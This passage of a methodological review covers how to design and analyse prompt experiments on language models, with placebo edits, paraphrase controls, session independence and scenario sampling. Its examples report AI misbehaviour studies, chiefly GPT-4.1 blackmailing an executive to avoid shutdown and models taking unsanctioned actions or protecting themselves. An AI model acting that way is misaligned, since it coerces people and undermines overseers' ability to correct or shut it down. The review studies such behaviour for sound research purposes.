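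A problem with this interpretation is that arms with the same settings on paper differ by 15 to 20 points between experiments, so something besides the environment's reaction probably changed. The later experiment's baseline, which had warnings only, had a rate of 70.3%. The earlier experiment included an arm with warnings only and everything else at the baseline, and its rate was 90.8%. The study's main experiment also had those settings, and the same model reached 86.4% there over 400 runs. With blocked tools, the rate was 79.7% in the earlier experiment and 64.1% in the later one.

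Every difference in the last column uses the same control arm, so if its rate of 70.3% is too low, all seven changes look more harmful than they are. If the differences were measured against 90.8% instead, utilitarian guidance would add 8 points, virtue guidance would add 2, and low stakes would lower the rate by 3. One reversal would disappear and the other two would shrink considerably. Mixing arms from two experiments doesn't give a sound estimate either, but it shows how much the result depends on the control arm's rate.

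The two sweeps gave Wang and colleagues good reason to suspect that the effect of utilitarian guidance depends on how the environment reacts. The sweeps cannot confirm this, because the environment's reaction varied together with whatever else changed between them. Four arms run side by side, with either blocked tools or warnings, each with and without the guidance, would show whether the interaction is real.

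### What the four studies say about frequency

The share of tested interactions that turned out to be real in these studies is a poor measure of how common interactions are. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only three of their 66 pairs of factors, and An and colleagues estimated four out of ten. Two of the three pairs in the Tencent experiment involve a level at which the outcome is impossible. The researchers also chose pairs where they expected an effect, which makes interactions seem more common, and most of them had too few sessions to detect a moderate interaction, which makes interactions seem rarer. There is no reason to think that these two errors cancel out.

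The studies show that large interactions between parts of a prompt occur, and that some of them reverse an effect. The best evidence is the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, which come from a balanced factorial with a great deal of data. These results contradict any general rule that such interactions can be ignored, but the results for the smaller Qwen3 models, tested with the same prompts, also contradict the idea that everything depends on everything else.

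There is stronger evidence that effects depend on the model than that they depend on other factors in the prompt. Directive control made GPT-5 and the three smaller Qwen3 models more likely to accept a wrong answer, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max less likely to. Irrelevant material had opposite effects on Anthropic's and Meta's models. An experiment that crosses every factor in the prompt on only one model can't detect these differences. With a fixed number of sessions, testing a second model may well be more useful than adding another factor.

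A reliable estimate of how often variables interact would need many full factorials on different behaviours, with every pair of variables analysed on a scale chosen in advance. Frey and colleagues could sort 66 engineering outcomes by the strength of their interactions because other researchers had published experiments that covered every combination. Some of the data for language models already exist. An and colleagues' 32 prompts could be used to estimate the six interactions between styles that nobody has yet reported, and Järviniemi and colleagues have released all their transcripts, from which others could estimate the interactions for the remaining pairs.

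## Whether one edit to a prompt changes only one thing

The wording that adds a factor to a prompt also changes other things, though the designs described so far treat a factor as one thing that is either in the prompt or not. Suppose the user in the spreadsheet experiment writes, "I need the summary in one hour." This sentence states a deadline, but it also lengthens the prompt, makes the request sound more demanding and pushes the text after it further down. The model may also infer things that nobody has mentioned, for example that the user is about to present the figures to a superior.

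Running more sessions or crossing the deadline with other factors won't separate these causes, because they always appear together. The 10-point drop in the spreadsheet example is the effect of the sentence, and attributing it to time pressure requires a further argument. *Compared to What?* calls this kind of edit a *compound treatment* because it combines the variable of interest with the text that expresses it.

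### The assumption behind a single wording

A researcher who tests one sentence and then writes about deadlines in general assumes that other wordings would have had the same effect. In causal inference, this assumption is called *treatment variation irrelevance*. For any two wordings w and w′ of the deadline, it requires

P(E | w) = P(E | w′),

where E is again that the assistant points out the error. If this is false, there is no single "effect of a deadline", only the effects of particular sentences and averages over them.

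An operator whose software inserts the same sentence into every request needs only that sentence's effect. Someone who wants to make a claim about deadlines needs an average over many wordings. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the catch rate between wordings. If an arm divides n sessions equally among W randomly chosen wordings, the variance of its average rate is roughly

σ_w²/W + p(1 − p)/n.

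Suppose the average rate is 70% and σ_w is 6 points. With 1,000 sessions on one wording, the standard error is about 6.2 points, and almost all of it comes from the choice of wording. With 100 sessions on each of ten wordings, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points.

### What the model assumes about the unstated situation

One edit to a prompt can also change what the model assumes without being told. Gui and Toubia (2023) studied such changes in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, using experiments where a language model plays a shopper. The November 2025 version covers 40 grocery products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the regular price. GPT-4o-mini saw one price per prompt and answered 50 times whether it would buy the product. About 1,000 people in the United States answered a similar survey.

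The people bought less as the price rose. The simulated shoppers bought more as the price rose from zero, then less as it rose further. This inverted U remained even without the results for free products.

In other prompts, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details they had not specified. When the stated price was higher, the model also generated a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer shelf life. These details may well vary with price in real shops, but an experiment on price is supposed to hold them fixed.

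Stating a missing detail to hold it fixed can help, but it can also become a treatment of its own. Describing each shopper's age, income and so on brought the curve closer to the human one but did not fully correct it. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often ignore such comparisons. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of background variables from 14 to 30, and the error fell at first and then rose. They attribute this to *focalism*, in which a decision-maker gives too much weight to whatever the description mentions.

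Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment. A prompt that only states a price can be read as a question about what a customer does when someone sets the price at random, or about what a customer does when the price happens to be at that level. The two questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. Their "unblinded" prompt states that the price is drawn at random from a specified range and that the customer sees only one price. This prompt reduced the prediction error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

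However, their own comparison changes two things at once. The blinded prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the unblinded one discloses the random draw and tells the model that it is an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the change of role. Two more prompts, one for a customer who knows about the random draw and one for an expert who does not, would complete a two-by-two design and separate the two changes.

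#### When an inference is part of the effect

In these simulations, the model stands in for people, so anything it wrongly assumes about them is an error. For a researcher studying the assistant itself, the same kind of assumption may be part of the effect being measured. Suppose the deadline leads the assistant to assume that the user is a busy executive, and this makes it less willing to raise problems. Real users who mention deadlines would get that effect too, so an estimate of the effect of mentioning a deadline should include it. The researcher would be wrong only to attribute the whole effect to time pressure.

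Unblinding is also risky here. A prompt stating that the researcher chose the deadline at random reveals to the assistant that it is in an experiment, which may change the behaviour under study.

#### A check for shifted assumptions

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, propose a way to detect such assumptions. They consider experiments in which simulated users try different versions of an AI agent. For example, two versions of a health coach might each meet a user whom the prompt describes only as a 30-year-old man. The model simulating him may start to play a serious athlete if the coach talks in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach talks in general terms. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*, and it means that a difference in satisfaction could come from the coaches or from the users.

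Let L be the stated description, X the unstated traits, a the arm and Y the outcome. The average outcome in an arm is

E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L).

In a randomised experiment on people, the last term would be P(x | L) in both arms, because people already have their traits when they enter the experiment. In the simulation, this term can depend on a.

Their check uses a *negative control outcome*, which is something that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race. The researcher measures how far its distribution Z moves between the arms:

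distance = ½ Σ_z |P(z | a = 1, L) − P(z | a = 0, L)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the spreadsheet experiment, the researcher could copy each request into a separate branch and ask what job the user probably has. If the answer is "manager" in 40% of branches without the deadline and 60% with it, and "analyst" in the rest, the distance is 0.2. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces some distance, which would average about 0.06 with two equally likely answers and 100 sessions per arm.

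A large distance is a warning, but a small one is reassuring only about the trait the researcher asked about. Asking might also lead the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add traits to the description and keep them the same in both arms. Traits relevant to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias substantially, while less relevant ones helped less consistently and sometimes increased it. This fits Gui and Toubia's finding that adding details eventually increases the error.

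### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

An edit may also change an answer because the model reacts to almost any change in its input. *Compared to What?* measures this reaction by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. When DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical exam questions about patients, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference, about seven questions, was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself good evidence of gender bias.

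The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. As the team raised the share of paraphrased tokens in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite would therefore make the edit look harmless. The team asked a model for paraphrases that matched the edit's share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest paraphrase that did not exceed the target.

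They then revisited MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models. They tested two Llama models on 100 cases, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added words of uncertainty or made the language more colourful. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

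Repeating the original prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. In 12 of those 14, it did not clearly change them more than a paraphrase did.

The method can detect real effects. Swapping the gender and asking whether the patient was male changed the two models' answers in 87% and 96% of cases. In another test, Qwen3-32B classified the subjects of 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the model was already nearly certain in most cases.

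The biographies also show why the direction of the changes matters. A paraphrase that changes 7% of answers from right to wrong and another 7% from wrong to right has a flip rate of 14% but leaves the overall rate unchanged, whereas the deadline lowers it. An edit can have a real effect in one direction even if it changes no more answers than a paraphrase does, so finding no difference in flip rate does not show that the edit has no effect. *Compared to What?* cautions that paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too high, and that its medical samples were small. Its null results mean that the tests could not distinguish the edit from a paraphrase.

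### Placebo edits

A *placebo edit* is similar to the treatment in length and form but leaves the factor under study unchanged. If the treatment adds a sentence, the placebo adds a neutral one. If the treatment deletes a sentence, the placebo instead deletes a neutral one of similar length.

An experiment on the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study shows how easily an edit meant to change one thing can change others. In the scenario, an AI agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. AI agents working without human input tested whether GPT-4.1 was more likely to blackmail him when an instruction encouraged it to work independently. One arm kept the instruction, one removed it, and one replaced it with a neutral sentence of about the same length on who maintains the agent's workspace. Each arm had 40 sessions. A separate model, which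 was not told the hypothesis, classified the emails.

| Arm | Instruction present | Neutral sentence present | Used the affair as leverage | Threatened the executive openly | Went through someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | no | 34 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Neutral replacement | no | yes | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Removal | no | no | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

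Removing the instruction did not visibly change whether the model used the affair. Open threats became less common in both edited arms. None of these differences remained significant after correction for the twelve comparisons, so chance could explain them.

Suppose a larger experiment found the same pattern of open threats, with the neutral replacement reducing them as much as the removal did. This could mean that the instruction encouraged open threats, since both edited arms lack it, or that any edit reduces them. The table contains three cells of a two-by-two factorial. The fourth would keep the instruction and add the neutral sentence. If open threats stayed at 30% there, the instruction would be the likely cause of the difference. If they fell to 10%, the neutral sentence would be enough to produce the drop.

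Comparing the neutral replacement with the removal does test whether prompt length and the presence of an extra sentence matter once the instruction is gone. The rates are close, but with 40 sessions per arm, the comparison would often miss a difference of less than about 20 points in open threats.

In a later comparison, the agents removed three passages at once: the instruction to work independently, a line telling the model not to wait for confirmation, and a prompt to consider what its situation meant for its goals. With 50 sessions per arm, GPT-4.1 directed the threat at the executive himself in 26% of sessions, down from 74%. It still used the affair in 90% of sessions, compared with 96% before, but more often by asking colleagues to put pressure on him. The shift was statistically clear, but nobody can tell from these two arms which of the three passages caused it.

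The outcome measure was also a problem. The scenario's original score counts only emails to the executive that contain the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and it fell from 78% to 26%. Anyone relying on that score would have thought that removing the passages prevented most of the blackmail.

#### Edits that never happen

A program usually makes these edits by searching for a passage and replacing it. In Python, the standard replacement command returns the original text without an error if it cannot find the passage. This happens, for example, if the search text has a long dash where the prompt has a hyphen. The treated arm is then identical to the control arm, and the researcher may report that the instruction has no effect.

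Partial failures are harder to notice. If a third of the prompts use a slightly different template and the replacement fails in those, a true effect of 10 points will measure as 6.7. The program should stop whenever an edit leaves the text unchanged. The researcher should also compare the complete prompts from neighbouring arms, since a replacement can change a second copy of the passage or leave a double space.

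### Splitting a bundle

If two parts of a bundle might each matter, the researcher can make them separate factors. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* does this with messages to a model whose command-line tool always fails. Once the model has made at least five attempts and its output has become less predictable, it receives one of five messages or none. The experiment ran Qwen3.5-4B on the same 50 tasks in each of the six arms. The table gives the share of tasks the model abandoned in the four arms that form the factorial.

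| | Impersonal | First person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical explanation | 8% | 12% |
| Reassurance | 14% | 36% |

With no message, the model abandoned 8% of the tasks. The abandonment rate differs by 28 percentage points between the technical notice and the first-person reassurance, the messages that the two earlier experiments compared. Using the first person adds 4 points to the rate for the technical message and 22 for the reassuring one, an interaction of 18 points.

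Another arm put the words of the first-person reassurance in random order, which kept the vocabulary and length but removed the grammar and meaning. The model again abandoned 8% of the tasks, so the words alone did not produce the effect. But shuffling also made the text much stranger than an ordinary message, and the model's attention weights were higher on it than on any of the other messages.

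The paper concludes that the effect requires both reassurance and the first person, but the evidence for this is rather weak. The interaction was significant only for the number of attempts, with a p-value of 0.046. For abandonment, the interaction was 18 points, which is not conclusive because its standard error is about 10 points if we treat the sessions as independent.

Each factor also still changes more than one thing. Both reassuring messages give the model permission to stop, while both technical ones only suggest another approach. Since the outcome is whether the model stops, the permission could affect it more than the reassurance does. In the first-person reassurance, the permission is the line "You can stop if you want", which a researcher could make a separate factor and cross with the rest of the message. The impersonal messages also begin with "System notice:", so changing the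 grammatical person also changes the apparent sender.

### Recognition of a known test

Models' training data includes descriptions of many famous experiments, so a prompt that resembles one may cue the behaviour expected of its participants. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by crossing two factors. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

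One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. In Bose's version, scripted agents write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols. The table shows how often OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B followed the group, with 120 trials in each cell.

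| | Routine task | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |

If Bose had run only the named textbook version, the model would have looked far more conformist than people, but it showed no conformity without the name. Two Llama models followed the group in less than 1% of trials in every cell, so the effect of the name also depends on the model.

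Naming the experiment also changes more than one thing. The name may help the model recognise the experiment and act like a participant, but the full label, "Asch conformity experiment", includes the word "conformity", which the model may take as an instruction. In some of the conforming replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer but then chose the group's answer, which fits both explanations. Bose suggests giving a task the wrong label, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, but has not yet run this test. Another option would be to name Asch and the line judgements without mentioning conformity.

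Switching from textbook to invented content also changes more than familiarity. The invented version was harder for the Llama models, which made errors on up to 10% of the symbol tasks when they worked alone. Bose used one fixed scenario of each kind, so a different invented scenario might have given a different result.

Memory of a textbook result cannot explain all of Bose's findings. Another experiment measured how much more often the model chose a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains instead of losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference was 62 points for the textbook scenario and 79 points for invented ones, but when the prompt didn't name it, the difference was close to zero for both. The model may have learned the general idea of the experiment and applied it to new scenarios.

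An edit can also change which sessions produce a usable answer. When Bose asked the model to divide points between two groups, naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% in the textbook version. Comparing only the remaining answers then means comparing two sets of sessions that were filtered differently. Researchers should report refusals as a separate outcome and keep those sessions in the total.

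### Several wordings per level

Testing several wordings of each level shows whether a result depends on one sentence, but a small sample can leave the answer unclear. In a five-day project in 2026, a team had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variations of prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, then ran them on 14 models. The variations ranged from typing errors to changes of tone. The team expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to vary less, but the results were too inconsistent to support either prediction.

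The small sample explains much of this. The team used only two or three original prompts per test, with 20 runs of each original and 4 of each variation. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the difference between one variation and its original has a standard error of about 27 percentage points. The 26 variations of one prompt, at 4 runs each, still provide 104 runs in total, which estimate the average rate over those wordings with a sampling error of about 5 points.

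The sycophancy test gave somewhat clearer results. In almost every model, changing the wording moved the score more than repeating the original prompt did. Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that pattern. But a hypothetical request is arguably a different request, so the change in meaning could have caused the increase.

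### Controls for the deadline

A researcher could use the following sentences for factor A of the spreadsheet experiment. The rates are invented, and the remark about checking is absent throughout.

| Version | Sentence added to the request | Assistant points out the error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | (none) | 80% |
| Placebo | I need the summary in one file. | 78% |
| Deadline | I need the summary in one hour. | 70% |
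| First paraphrase | The summary is due an hour from now. | 73% |
| Second paraphrase | I have to hand in the summary within the next hour. | 64% |

The placebo differs from the original deadline in one word. It has the same length, position and demanding "I need", so the 8-point difference between them comes from replacing "file" with "hour". The other 2 points of the original 10-point effect come from adding a sentence of this form. The three deadline wordings average 69%, 9 points below the placebo, and individually fall 5 to 14 points below it.

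The paraphrases differ slightly in meaning. "Due" leaves open who set the deadline, while "hand in" suggests that the user has to answer to someone else. If the second paraphrase does have a larger effect, that difference in meaning would be worth testing as a factor.

Comparing the deadline with the placebo instead of the bare request also takes more sessions, because the difference is smaller. With rates of 80% and 70%, about 290 sessions per arm give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With rates of 78% and 70%, the same chance requires about 470 per arm.

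In a factorial experiment, prompts that contain more factors are usually longer. The researcher can avoid this by giving each factor its own placebo sentence, used whenever the factor is absent, so that every prompt has the same number of sentences. Putting the sentences in random order prevents any one factor from always coming last, just before the model answers. This design no longer includes the bare request, so a researcher who wants to know how the assistant behaves without additions needs a separate arm for it.

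### What the controls leave unresolved

A placebo edit is useful only if it doesn't itself affect the behaviour being measured, and the researcher can't tell that from its wording. The sentence "I need the summary in one file" might make the assistant concentrate on formatting and overlook the error. Testing a second placebo with different content would help to reveal such an effect, but both placebos could have the same one.

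Paraphrases have a similar weakness. All three deadline sentences may also suggest an impatient user. If they produced the same result, this would show that the result does not depend on one choice of words, but not whether it comes from the shortage of time or the impression of impatience. A researcher can try to separate the two with requests such as "It's due in an hour, which is plenty of time" and "This really matters to me, but there's no deadline". Crossing the time limit with the urgency of the tone gives an estimate of the effect of each, although the first new sentence also adds reassurance and the second adds importance.

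There is also no complete list of ways to state a deadline, so the average depends on which wordings the researcher includes. If the claim is about real users, the wordings should come from real requests, in roughly the proportions people use them. Such requests will often combine a deadline with an apology, a job title or an explanation. Removing these additions makes the cause easier to identify but the prompt less like what users write.

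## Whether the sessions are independent, simultaneous and representative

A well-designed edit can still give a wrong result if the sessions that test it are not comparable. Opening a new chat window used to be enough to get a fresh session, but chat products now carry information about a user from one conversation into the next. If a researcher tests the deadline in one chat and then runs the control in another, the second chat may begin with a stored note that this user is short of time.

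### Links between separate sessions

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. ChatGPT looks for old information only when it seems likely to improve a response, so a few replies without a trace of earlier chats do not prove that memory is off.

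Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives an example close to the spreadsheet experiment, in which a user mentions that a deadline moved and "your next conversation already knows". Cowork, Anthropic's agent product, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. Putting each arm in its own project may not prevent this. One version of the help page describes each project's memory as separate, but according to another, a project also uses the account's memory unless the user turns this off.

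Researchers have often used temporary chats to avoid memory, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* once said that these chats "won't use memory". But OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* now tells users to choose between a personalised and an unpersonalised version before the first message, and only the unpersonalised one ignores memories and custom instructions. Zahn's news article *ChatGPT* (2026) traces the change to release notes from late August 2026. The notes named only paid plans, but Zahn also found the new menu on a free account.

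Even an unpersonalised chat may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. This is unlikely to affect a study of spreadsheet summaries, but it could affect one of dangerous requests. Claude's incognito chats neither use nor add to memory, but they can still access the user's personal preferences and styles (Anthropic, *Use incognito chats*). A researcher using a chat product therefore has to clear these settings or keep them identical in every arm.

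Using the API avoids most of these problems, because the developer's program decides what history each request contains. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but a stored response enters a later context only if the program refers to it.

Mistakes in that program can still look like leakage. In the OpenAI forum thread *Possible context leakage between API calls?*, a developer had removed every mention of a gear icon from the instructions, yet the model still asked about one. Another user replied that this could happen if the program resent an earlier answer mentioning the gear as part of the history. The model might also suggest a gear icon unprompted. The developer denied using stored conversations, and the cause remained unclear. Saving the full text of each request would show whether the program was resending such an answer. Sending the edited request from an account that had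 never mentioned a gear would show how often the model brings one up anyway.

Researchers have begun to report this risk routinely. In their 2026 checklist for behavioural studies, Feuerriegel and colleagues ask whether the sessions included "persistent memory across interactions" and warn that other chat windows can influence outputs even when nobody intends it. Marks and Vollberg, who completed the checklist for their work on ratings of money, answered no because every call was independent and they had used none of the provider's memory features.

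Turning memory off also makes the sessions less like those of the many real users who have it on. If that matters, the researcher can put the same short user profile in every prompt, or make the profile a factor and cross it with the deadline. Either way, the researcher controls what user information the model receives.

#### Files, tools and retries

Agents can affect each other through the files and tools they share. If one agent corrects the error in a spreadsheet and saves the file, the next agent has no error to find, and the researcher wrongly records that it missed one. Running the agents in parallel makes this worse, since one can change a file while another is reading it. Each session needs its own copy of the files and a new workspace, and the program should check that both match the original before the session starts.

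Retries are harder to notice. If a program sends the failed reply back with a request to correct its format, the session becomes a two-turn conversation with carryover. Starting again from the original prompt avoids this, but can still bias the results if the reason for the retry is related to the outcome.

For example, suppose that in 20% of control sessions the assistant points out the error and asks for a corrected file instead of writing the summary. With a deadline, it does this in only 5% of sessions. A program that reruns every session without a summary discards these successes:

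Control: (80 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 75%

Deadline: (70 − 5)/(100 − 5) = 68%

The 10-point effect has shrunk to less than 7 points. A program should therefore retry only after faults unrelated to the reply, such as a lost connection, and log every attempt. Time limits also need care, because one arm may produce longer answers and exceed them more often.

### Shared servers

Sessions also share hardware with other people's requests, which can change an answer even though no text passes between them. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how it splits up long sums. Splitting a sum differently can change the result, because computers round numbers as they add them. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference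 can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that changes in batch size are the main reason identical requests get different answers even without random sampling. Batch size varies with the load on the server (Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison, 2025). The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot choose which batch a request joins (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

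The effect can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs of the same tests at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities on several models and types of processor. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it most affects answers to which a model assigns intermediate probabilities.

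Providers could remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab released routines that give a request the same result in any batch. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, built on those routines (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). But *LLM-42* (2026) measured a substantial loss of speed and suggests that this may be why deterministic running is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

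A researcher who compares rates doesn't need identical answers. Batching adds to the chance differences between sessions, but averaging over many sessions reduces this variation. Batching biases the comparison if one arm runs when the servers are busy and the other when they are quiet.

### Arms that run at different times

Load is only one of the things that can change between two runs. In the earlier example of control sessions on Monday and deadline sessions on Friday, the measured difference has two parts:

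P_Fri(E | deadline) − P_Mon(E | control) = [P_Fri(E | deadline) − P_Fri(E | control)] + [P_Fri(E | control) − P_Mon(E | control)]

As before, E means that the assistant points out the error. The first bracket is the deadline's effect on Friday, and the second is the change in the assistant since Monday. If an update lowers the control rate from 80% to 74% and the deadline lowers it by a further 10 points, the researcher will measure a drop of 16 points. Running more sessions on the same two days would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the 6-point error.

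A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. When Huang and Zhang (2026) repeated identical prompts on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one effect moved by 29 points, though the repeat does not show what had changed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on changes in ChatGPT, and advises researchers to archive their inputs and outputs because behaviour may change even under a fixed version identifier. These examples show that such changes occur but not how often.

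Gateways, which pass requests on to several providers, are another possible source of change. Marks and Vollberg warn that OpenRouter may send requests for the same named model to different servers or to differently compressed copies, and that it offers no fixed snapshots. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, more than the effect of the deadline in the spreadsheet example.

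A provider can also withdraw a model before a study is finished. Marks and Vollberg ran one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, in February 2026, but the provider withdrew it before they collected their main data in June with corrected prompts. Comparisons between it and the other models are therefore confounded by date and prompt wording, and Marks and Vollberg treat its results as preliminary.

#### Random order in complete blocks

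Running the arms "in parallel" does not always make them simultaneous. If a program queues 500 control requests and then 500 deadline requests, and the provider accepts 50 at a time, most of the control arm will finish before the deadline arm starts. Even arms that run at the same time may run on different servers, for example if the researcher uses a separate account for each.

The usual remedy is to run complete *blocks*, like the batches in the DeepSeek experiment, and to shuffle the order of the arms within each block. Suppose an update after 60% of the blocks lowers the catch rate by 6 points in every arm. Each arm's average then falls by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points, and the differences between arms do not change. Shuffling all the sessions without blocks would also prevent systematic bias, but one arm could still, by chance, have more of its sessions after the update.

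The order of arms within a block has to be random because going first can affect an arm's output. A server may save its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* studies how this reuse changes outputs, sending requests one at a time to rule out batching as the cause. If the control always went first, it might be the only arm in each block to run without the saved calculations.

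Blocks can't correct for an update that changes the effect itself. If the deadline lowers scores by 10 points before the update and 20 afterwards, the estimated effect will be an average that depends on when the update arrived. Researchers should therefore use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one. Vaccaro recommends naming the exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4, and recording the date of access. For an open-weight model, researchers should record the exact parameter file and how it was compressed. Comparing the first and second halves of the experiment may reveal a change that isn't reflected in the version name.

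### Many runs of one scenario

A result from a thousand runs on one spreadsheet may not hold for another file, another kind of error or another user. Replaying one transcript has the same limit.

Let σ_τ be the standard deviation of the deadline's true effect between scenarios. With S randomly chosen scenarios and n sessions per arm in each, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

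σ_τ²/S + [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(S·n),

where p₀ and p₁ are the average rates in the control and deadline arms. Statisticians call this treating the scenario as a *random effect*, because they regard the scenarios as a sample from a larger population. More sessions shrink only the second term. The table shows what happens with 1,000 sessions in total, rates of 80% and 70%, and a σ_τ of 15 points.

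| Scenarios | Sessions per arm in each scenario | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.2 points |
| 10 | 50 | 5.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.8 points |

With only one scenario, ordinary software would report a standard error of 2.7 points, which is right for that scenario but far too small for spreadsheets in general. The researcher can't detect this problem from the data, because estimating σ_τ takes at least two scenarios.

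Writing scenarios takes time, so 500 may not be practical. If preparing one scenario costs as much as c sessions, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

n = √(c · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (2σ_τ²)).

With the figures above, the best number of sessions per arm is about 9 if writing a scenario uses as much of the budget as running 10 sessions, and about 20 if it uses as much as running 50. Beyond that number, the researcher gains more by writing another scenario than by running more sessions of the same one.

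The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the researcher wants to describe, and hand-written scenarios rarely are. Variations on one story also provide less evidence than separate stories. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 11 environments, but in three of them the same kind of assistant chooses messages for a chief executive. They found it hard to write environments in which all their factors made sense, and call this a major limit on the strength of their evidence.

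Their statistical model gives each pairing of language model and environment its own baseline, so an environment with a high rate of misbehaviour does not distort the estimates. However, the pooled analysis assumes that each factor has the same effect in every environment. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty about the average effect across these 11 environments, and would probably be wider if they also covered new ones.

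### Circular analysis

Researchers studying unusual behaviour may have to search for a scenario in which it happens at all. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. They warn that a comparison made after such a search can show an effect that does not exist.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe an error they call *circular analysis*. In their example, a researcher writes a scenario in which a model faces discontinuation. The model behaves well, so the researcher keeps changing the scenario until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat of discontinuation, sees less misbehaviour and concludes that the model was protecting itself. But the researcher had chosen every other detail because it produced misbehaviour in combination with the threat. Almost any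 change to a scenario selected in this way will tend to bring the behaviour back towards its usual rate.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a scenario's rate of misbehaviour is the overall average plus two independent, normally distributed amounts. One amount, a, belongs to the scenario with or without the threat. The other, d, belongs to one exact version of the text, and removing the threat replaces it with a new random value. The threat has no effect on average. If a selected version exceeds the average by x, the part that should remain after the edit is

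x · σ_a²/(σ_a² + σ_d²),

where σ_a² and σ_d² are the variances of the two amounts.

If the variances are equal, half of the excess disappears. With an average rate of 20% and a selected version at 60%, the rate without the threat would be about 40%, and the researcher would report that the threat adds 20 points. Running each version thousands of times would not help, because 60% is that version's true rate and not a lucky sample. A placebo edit could expose the problem, since removing an irrelevant detail should lower the rate by about as much.

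When the UK team changed an environment to bring out more unsanctioned behaviour, they tested the change on randomly drawn settings of the factors, instead of only on the setting most likely to produce the behaviour. This favoured changes that raised the rate across settings. They also chose the models for these tests at random, to avoid tailoring the environments to a single model.

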